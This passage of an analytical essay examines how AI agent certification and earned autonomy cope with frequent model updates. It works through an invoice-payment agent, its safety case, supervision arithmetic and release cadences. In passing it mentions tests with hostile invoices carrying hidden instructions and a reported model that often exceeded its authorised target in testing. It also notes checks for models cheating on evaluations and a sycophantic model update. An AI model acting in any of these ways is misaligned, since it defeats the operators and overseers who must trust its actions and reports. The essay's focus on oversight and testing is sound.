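The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents, sets a similar condition. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, AIUC prefers targeted reassessment to full reassessment where a company can demonstrate which parts a change does not affect.

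### Certificates that agents can get today

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its certification standard for agents, in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a standard with more than 50 controls, an annual audit by an accredited firm and quarterly technical tests by AIUC. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, estimates in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

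Established institutions have begun to take part. BSI, the British standards organisation, now offers AIUC certification (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint certification with AIUC in October. The example closest to the invoice agent is BlackLine, which said in November that it was the first company with an agent platform for financial operations to earn the AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

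Quarterly tests can leave a long gap after an update. If a company replaced its agent's model the day after a test, and the agent handled 50 invoices each working day, it would process more than 3,000 before the next test. AIUC-1 calls for a policy and records for approving changes, including the choice of model, so somebody at the certified company should approve the replacement. Schellman's account of the assessment doesn't mention an independent retest at that point.

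AIUC recommends more than this to the Financial Stability Board, and its list of triggers for reassessment includes changes to the model version, prompts, tools, memory, permissions and approval thresholds. But these are suggestions for regulators and don't necessarily bind certificate holders. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

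He also describes a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since it would lose money on a bad agent. That argument is fair for losses the policies cover, but the incentive gives less protection against harm to people who can't claim.

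Other schemes deal with updates differently. ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages AI, so the certificate can stay valid when the company replaces one agent's model, but it provides little evidence about the new model. The testing company UL issues a three-year certificate with annual inspections, and AI CERTs reports that UL can suspend it if the product changes. Responding to changes in this way suits agents better than relying on scheduled checks alone, provided that UL learns of the change.

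According to AIUC, the Financial Stability Board's draft guidance already calls for version control, monitoring of changes by providers, and reassessment after certain events. AIUC mainly wants the final version to define "material change".

The White House accord of September 2026 is much less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the six companies that signed it agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments mentions model updates, so a developer could release a new model a month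 after an audit without breaking any of them, although the January standards could still cover updates.

Auditors want clearer rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord's provisions for independent assessment. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both commentaries come from the auditing business, which would gain from stricter requirements, but the problem they describe is plausible.

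### An illustration with three changes

This example uses invented numbers. The invoice company now lets its agent release up to 20 payments a day, each of at most $5,000 and only to confirmed accounts. The clerk approves the rest. The head of engineering and the finance manager have signed a list of the agent's configuration. The list includes a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if the file does. Every morning, a program compares the running agent with the list and blocks the agent if they differ.

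The company sorts changes into three classes:

- **Minor:** the model, tools and permissions stay the same. Engineers compare the old and new versions on stored tasks.
- **Contained:** the agent gains an action that other controls can limit. Engineers test the claims that the action affects.
- **Major:** the model changes, or engineers can't trace what a change affects. They need new evidence for every claim about the agent's decisions.

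Its safety case has six claims. In the table, "recheck" means the company can keep relying on a claim if the old and new versions give equally good results, and "lapses" means it can't rely on the claim until it has new evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Reworded prompt (minor) | New payment tool (contained) | New model (major) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 invoices the clerk checked | Recheck | Recheck | Lapses |
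| The agent ignores instructions hidden in invoices | 300 hostile test invoices | Recheck | Lapses for the tool | Lapses |
| The agent sends invoices it can't match to the clerk | 300 defective test invoices | Recheck | Recheck | Lapses |
| The bank interface enforces the payment limits | Tests of its code | Stands | Lapses for the tool | Stands |
| Staff can recall a wrong payment within a day | Monthly drills | Stands | Lapses for the tool | Stands |
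| The running agent matches the signed list | Morning comparison and tests for silent updates | Sign a new list | Sign a new list | Sign a new list and save new reference answers |

When the prompt is reworded, engineers run the 3,000 stored invoices and the 600 hostile and defective ones through the new version in a sandbox. At 10 cents each, this costs $360. The old prompt stays in use until the new one passes, so the agent keeps its permissions throughout.

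The clerk has already confirmed the correct payment for each stored invoice, so 3,000 correct results would be direct evidence about the new version. They would support the same limit of 1 in 1,000 as before, without another 12 weeks of approvals. The test requires a sandbox that reproduces the order database as it was on each date, and stored invoices that engineers haven't used to adjust the prompt.

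**The new payment tool.** The bank begins to offer instant transfers, which nobody can recall. Engineers can build payment limits into the new tool and test whether a hostile invoice can make the agent misuse it. AIUC's hypothetical example for banks includes similar tests that try to provoke unauthorised actions, and it lists human approval as an extra control for sensitive tools. But no test can restore the claim that staff can recall a wrong payment. The company must either have the clerk approve every instant transfer or replace that claim, perhaps with one that no instant transfer can exceed $200.

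In the meantime, the agent can keep making ordinary payments if its configuration doesn't yet include the tool. Before adding the tool, engineers also rerun ordinary invoices to check that the agent doesn't pay any of them twice, once through each tool.

When the company changes the model, all three claims about the agent's decisions lapse, but the payment limits still cap the possible loss at $100,000 a day. The old model stays in use while the new one is tested, first on the stored invoices and then by preparing payments for live ones. The clerk checks these payments, but the company doesn't send them.

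The company could return permissions gradually. Suppose it accepts an expected loss of up to $L$ dollars a day from wrong payments. After $n$ live invoices without an error, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so the total that the agent may release each day is

$$E = \frac{L\,n}{3}$$

With $L = 100$, the new model could release $10,000 a day, or 20 payments of up to $500, after 300 clean invoices, which would take six working days. The daily total would rise to about $33,000 after 1,000 clean invoices and reach the old $100,000 after 3,000. If the provider retired the old model after 60 days, the new one would have about 2,100 clean invoices and could release $70,000 a day.

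An error would reduce the allowance without ending it. With one failure in 1,000 invoices, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3 to 4.7 in 1,000, and the daily allowance falls from $33,000 to $21,000. The formula covers only ordinary mistakes. A fraudster who gained control of the agent could take the whole allowance in a day, so the company should never set the allowance higher than the amount it can afford to lose.

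### Should failures carry over more readily than successes?

Resetting an agent's track record deletes its failures as well as its successes, which gives people some reason to want a reset. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem among people who deal with each other online in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Someone who can easily get a new name can cheat under the old one and return as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, but honest newcomers then suffer for what others did. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement supports significantly more cooperation as long as new names are easy to get.

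If every new version of an agent starts with no track record and a period of close supervision, a vendor could sometimes reduce the remaining supervision by releasing a new version. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, an agent needs about 3,000 tasks if it never fails, 4,740 with one failure and 7,750 with three. Suppose an agent has made three errors in 2,000 invoices. It needs 5,750 more invoices without an error under its current version number, but only 3,000 after a reset. Its vendor could avoid supervising 2,750 invoices by making a small change and calling the result version 2. If the agent had made only one error in 2,000 invoices, a reset wouldn't help, because it would need only 2,740 more under its current version number.

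Carrying over the failures without the successes would be too harsh. An agent with three errors in 30,000 invoices has a good record, but a successor that inherited only the errors would need 7,750 clean invoices to be recertified, far more than an agent with no history would need. Companies would have a reason to delay updates, including security fixes, and to avoid reporting errors.

A better rule is to calculate the requirement from the full old record and again from zero, then use the larger number. The successor to the agent with three errors in 2,000 invoices would need 5,750 error-free ones, and the successor to the agent with three in 30,000 would need 3,000. Changing versions could then never shorten supervision. The rule would still require extra supervision for a new model that no longer has its predecessor's faults, so an independent reviewer might allow exceptions where the cause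 of an error is clear and the fix removes it.

Friedman and Resnick also discuss two other options. Entry fees let others trust newcomers but exclude people with little to gain from taking part. The other option is to give everyone a free name that nobody can replace. For agents, the simplest equivalent of a permanent name is to keep the record under the company that builds or runs the agent, with every version listed. This matters most for agent vendors and for teams that want to remove a clerk. It matters less for a model provider like OpenAI, which doesn't release a new model to escape one customer's invoice errors.

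### Who can certify a change that the operator can't see?

Recertifying an agent takes both the model provider and the customer. The provider doesn't know how a model change affects a particular customer's invoices, so the customer has to test that. Because the customer can't inspect the model, it needs the provider to explain what changed. AIUC recommends that providers give consistent information and notice of changes, and that many customers share the results of the same audits. Each financial institution would still assess its own configured system, because a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular agent has suitable tools, permissions and controls.

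An auditor with access to the provider's systems could confirm that a model's weights, safety settings and serving software were the same on two dates, which no customer can do. Every customer could use that confirmation. The auditors due under the White House accord might be able to provide it, but the published commitments don't include this task.

Without notice from the provider, the company would have to rely on its own tests to detect silent updates. If a test flagged one, the safest response would be to treat the model as new and send every payment to the clerk again. This is more disruptive than a planned replacement because the old version is no longer available in the meantime. Under the rule above, the agent could start releasing small payments again after six working days.

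Some of the cost is easy to estimate. If the clerk takes two minutes per invoice and costs $40 an hour, checking 300 invoices costs $400 and checking 3,000 costs $4,000. Rerunning the 3,000 stored invoices adds $300. For many companies, the engineering would cost more, because most model swaps in VentureBeat's survey took weeks of extra work.

Formal certification is harder to fit around updates. Marshall notes that a new best model arrives every few months. A company that changed models three times a year and repeated a four-to-eight-week certification each time would be in certification for 12 to 24 weeks a year. Outside recertification of every new model is practical only if the renewal is much shorter than the original process, or if a vendor can spread the cost. A vendor with 500 customers on the same configuration could test a new model for $50,000, or $100 per customer. Each customer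 would still have to check its own invoices, permissions and bank limits.

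## Do frequent model updates make earned autonomy unworkable?

Frequent model updates make earned autonomy unworkable when a single failure would be very damaging, or when an agent completes too few tasks to build a record before its model changes. Earned autonomy usually remains practical for routine work where errors are small or reversible.

### Always a newcomer in charge

If a company replaces models faster than agents can build records, the agent in use never has a sufficient record. The company can then either supervise every version for its whole life, in which case no agent earns autonomy, or let each new version act on its predecessor's record, which gives the new version autonomy it hasn't earned.

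Zander, who runs ten scheduled agents for himself and his clients, describes this problem in *The Next Model Shipped Before My Last One Finished Probation*. He recalls that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later. When a reader asked whether he tested each agent on a fixed set of cases before changing its model, he admitted that he had only counted tokens.

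### Days of evidence and the life of a version

By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate below $p$ takes about $3/p$ tasks without a failure. An agent that does $r$ tasks a day therefore needs

$$T = \frac{3}{p\,r} \text{ days}$$

| Failure rate to support | Clean tasks needed | At 20 tasks a day | At 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days | 43 minutes |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 days | 7 hours |
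| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years | 30 days |

These times assume that the agent never fails, so many good agents would need longer.

New models arrive much more often than every 150 days. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An agent that did 20 tasks a day and switched models every two and a half months would have about 1,500 clean tasks at each switch, enough to support a failure-rate limit of only 1 in 500.

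But a release doesn't force anyone to switch. A retirement does, and it comes much later. Of the models that Anthropic retired in 2026, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 12 months old and Haiku 3 was 25 months old. If a company uses a version for $L$ days, the agent can work without supervision for at most this share of the time:

$$1 - \frac{T}{L}$$

For the agent with 20 tasks a day and a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is 59% if the company keeps each version for a year and about 80% if it keeps each for 25 months. Building the new version's record while the old version stays in use doesn't reduce the work, because somebody still has to check 3,000 results.

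So the objection is weaker than it looks from release dates, at least for a limit of 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, an agent doing 20 tasks a day would need 41 years to show that it meets the limit, and no provider keeps a model available that long.

### Ten thousand tasks from one model

A fleet, meaning many copies of one agent working at once, can collect 3,000 results in a morning. This answers the objection less fully than it seems to, because the copies share their weights and prompt. If one copy misreads an invoice, the others probably will too.

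METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If $m$ results have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth roughly

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

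independent ones. If GPT-5 solved the mixed tasks half the time, the correlation between two runs of the same task was about 0.67. METR runs each task six times, and those six runs would be worth about 1.4 runs on separate tasks.

An invoice agent fails far less often, but the formula also applies to invoices that share a template. Suppose a fleet's 10,000 daily invoices come from 500 suppliers, and the results for any one supplier have a correlation of 0.5. Each supplier then counts for at most two independent tasks, however many invoices it sends. The fleet's record would never exceed the equivalent of 1,000 independent tasks without new suppliers, which is too few to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Seven hours of work also include no month-end and no change in the tax rules.

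A fleet does damage as quickly as it gathers evidence. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it makes ten mistakes a day, while an agent with 20 tasks a day makes one every 50 days. Suppose a company therefore limits the number of failures per day, $h$, instead of the failure rate per task. The permitted rate per task is then $h/r$, and the time needed becomes

$$T = \frac{3}{(h/r)\,r} = \frac{3}{h}$$

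A company that accepts at most one serious failure a year needs three years without one, whether its agents handle 20 tasks a day or 10,000. None of the retired models above lasted that long.

### Longer tasks for each new model

The discussion so far has assumed that the new version does the same job as the old one. But a company may give a more capable model more ambitious work, on which no earlier version has a record.

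METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year, the minimum life of a Claude snapshot. A single release can also bring a large jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though the second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

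Suppose the invoice company's new model seems able to close the month's accounts, which takes an accountant a week. Thousands of correctly processed invoices are weak evidence about this job, much as Ariane 4's flights were weak evidence about Ariane 5's trajectory. A record on the new job would also grow slowly. If an invoice takes a person 15 minutes, 3,000 invoices represent 750 hours of work, while 3,000 week-long tasks represent 120,000 hours, or about 60 years for one person. Checking the results would take less time than doing the tasks, but probably still years.

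The time horizon doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over, because a model fails half of the tasks at that length. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

How fast real work will change is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, whereas one plausible error in the human task times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

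A company also doesn't have to use the extra capability. Invoices haven't grown longer since last year, and if the agent's job of processing them stays the same, this part of the objection doesn't apply to it.

### Skipping releases

The simplest way to handle frequent updates is to stay on a fixed snapshot and skip most new models, which often means giving up little. Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. A company whose agent already worked well on Carbon could have skipped Neon.

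Other releases are harder to skip. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, often went beyond its authorised target, unlike GPT-6 Astra. A company's Sol agent might have a spotless record only because it had never been given a task it couldn't finish. If the company stayed with Sol to protect that record, it would also keep the model's tendency to exceed its authorisation.

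The software around a snapshot also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 include a new API version, client libraries with breaking changes, and one month's notice that Opus 4.8 would lose its fast mode. Anthropic also warns that models scheduled for retirement are likely to be less reliable than active ones, so a track record may become less useful even before the model is retired.

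Some model names keep working after the model is replaced. Google announced on 2 November that it would send requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) points out that a mobile app with the old name in its code keeps using that name until each user updates the app. A company with such an app could end up running its agent on a new model it hasn't tested.

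Keeping a second provider's model as a backup may not help much either. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists the shutdowns of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 within two weeks. A company that used Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in reserve would have had to qualify two replacements at once.

Updating once a year is a reasonable compromise for an agent with 20 tasks a day, since the agent can then work unsupervised up to 59% of the time. But each update is a bigger change. After a year of tenfold growth in time horizons, it is hard to argue that the new model closely resembles the old one, and the case for carrying over part of the record depends on that resemblance.

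### Getting the evidence sooner

Carrying over a discounted record saves a low-volume agent little time unless the discount is small. If the agent completed 3,000 clean tasks with the old version, counting each as a tenth of a new task cuts the wait from 150 days to 135. Counting each as half a new task cuts it to 75 days, about the interval between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the company would need good evidence to give the old tasks that much weight.

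Checking only the tasks on which the old and new versions disagree is quicker, but each update adds an allowance for disagreement to the limit on the failure rate. If each allowance is 1 in 1,000, a limit that starts at 1 in 1,000 grows to 13 in 1,000 after a year of monthly updates. Confidence in the combined limit also falls. The company would need to check a fresh set of results directly from time to time.

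Rerunning stored tasks is the most effective remedy for routine work. The invoice company could put a new model through its 3,000 checked invoices for about $300, well before the next release. It couldn't use the same method to support a limit of 1 in 100,000, which would require 300,000 invoices. Running them would cost only $30,000, but at 50 invoices each working day, collecting them would take 23 years.

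Testing also takes more human work than you would expect from the price of computing. METR's standard evaluation of about 1,000 runs could in theory be done in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and people must check whether the model passed without cheating. One 2026 version of METR's results had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

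AI could eventually do more of this work, but designing tests still seems to need people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful. This limitation matters less for invoices, where the company already has good test cases, than for the longer jobs that new models make possible.

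Zander's new procedure is much smaller. For an agent that writes a morning briefing, he replays 15 real cases through the old and new models: eight ordinary ones, four awkward ones and three in which a tool fails. The new model must take no unsafe actions and break none of the agent's rules. It then does three scheduled runs in which it can only save drafts, while the old model runs alongside. After any breach, the old model takes over again before the next run. He also records which model answered each request, because Fable 5 can pass some requests to Opus 4.8.

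An agent that runs daily could finish this in less than a week, so the next release would rarely interrupt it. Even 15 perfect results on representative tasks would only be evidence that the failure rate is below 18%. That may be enough for a briefing that its reader can correct, but not for unsupervised payments.

### Matching permissions to the possible harm

Zander can accept a short test because a bad briefing does little damage. The same reasoning can be put into numbers. Let $H$ be the cost of one failure and $A$ the expected loss per day that the company accepts. The failure rate must then satisfy $p\,r\,H \le A$, and the time needed to support it is

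$$T = \frac{3H}{A}$$

If the invoice company accepts an expected loss of $100 a day, it needs 15 clean days when each wrong payment costs $500, 150 when each costs $5,000, and about four years' worth when each costs $50,000. If staff can recover nine out of ten wrong payments in full, the average cost of a failure and the number of clean days needed both fall to a tenth.

A version can earn autonomy from its own live work only if $T$ is shorter than the version's life. By the formula, this means the company must be able to tolerate more than three such failures during that life. If it can't, it will retire the version before the record is long enough.

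A $500 limit that the bank interface enforces stays in place when the model changes, and the agent's record determines when the company can raise it. A defender of the objection could reply, with some truth, that an agent with such a limit has not earned anything, since the company trusts the limit and not the agent.

Limits on harm don't work for every job. An agent that can send confidential files to the wrong person may do most of the possible damage in one action, and nobody can undo it. When the harm falls on outsiders, the company also shouldn't set $A$ by how much loss it could bear.

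### A record for the update process

Instead of judging each version separately, a company could judge the process that produces and checks the updates, as Waymo's combined mileage does. Each update then counts as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates are harmful, the process needs 59 good ones in a row:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$$

That takes almost five years at one update a month, and would take about two at Google's recent pace. Frequent updates make it easier to build a record for the update process, even though they leave less time to build one for any single version. The result would also give a company the probability of a bad update, which it needs to discount old records.

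The difficulty is telling whether an update was good. If an agent does 20 tasks a day and changes models every 12 days, each version does 240 tasks. A version that failed on 1 task in 200, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000, would still have a 30% chance of getting through all 240 without a failure. Only an operator with many tasks, or a vendor that pools results from many customers, could reliably detect an update that bad.

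The process must also stay much the same, and a model developer's process often changes. OpenAI changed its release rules after a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and new training methods can introduce faults that earlier updates could not have had. An operator's process of testing, limited release and rollback is easier to keep constant, even when the operator changes providers. So a record of that process is probably the better basis for credit, provided it includes every bad update that got past the checks.

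### Where the objection holds

The next table applies the arithmetic to six cases. The payment agents make 20 payments a day, and their company accepts an expected loss of $100 a day.

| Agent | How often the model changes | Clean record needed | Can a version's own live record suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments costing up to $500 if wrong | Every 2.5 months | 15 days | Yes |
| Payments costing up to $5,000 if wrong | Every 2.5 months | 150 days | No |
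| Payments costing up to $5,000 if wrong | Once a year | 150 days | Yes, after five months of supervision |
| Fleet with 10,000 varied tasks a day and a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Every two weeks | 7 hours, or some days if tasks are related | Yes |
| Fleet that may cause at most one serious failure a year | At least every 25 months | 3 years | No |
| One week-long task finished each day, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 | At any current rate | 8 years | No |

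Autonomy can still be workable where the last column is "no". In the second row, the company could rerun 3,000 stored invoices before each change, or lower the payment limit until the new model has a longer record. It has no such option in the last two rows. Nobody has thousands of checked examples of week-long tasks, and a version's live record is too short to show that a failure happens less than once a year. In those cases, earned autonomy is unworkable unless the company can reduce the harm by other means, and updating less often within a model's normal life would not change that.
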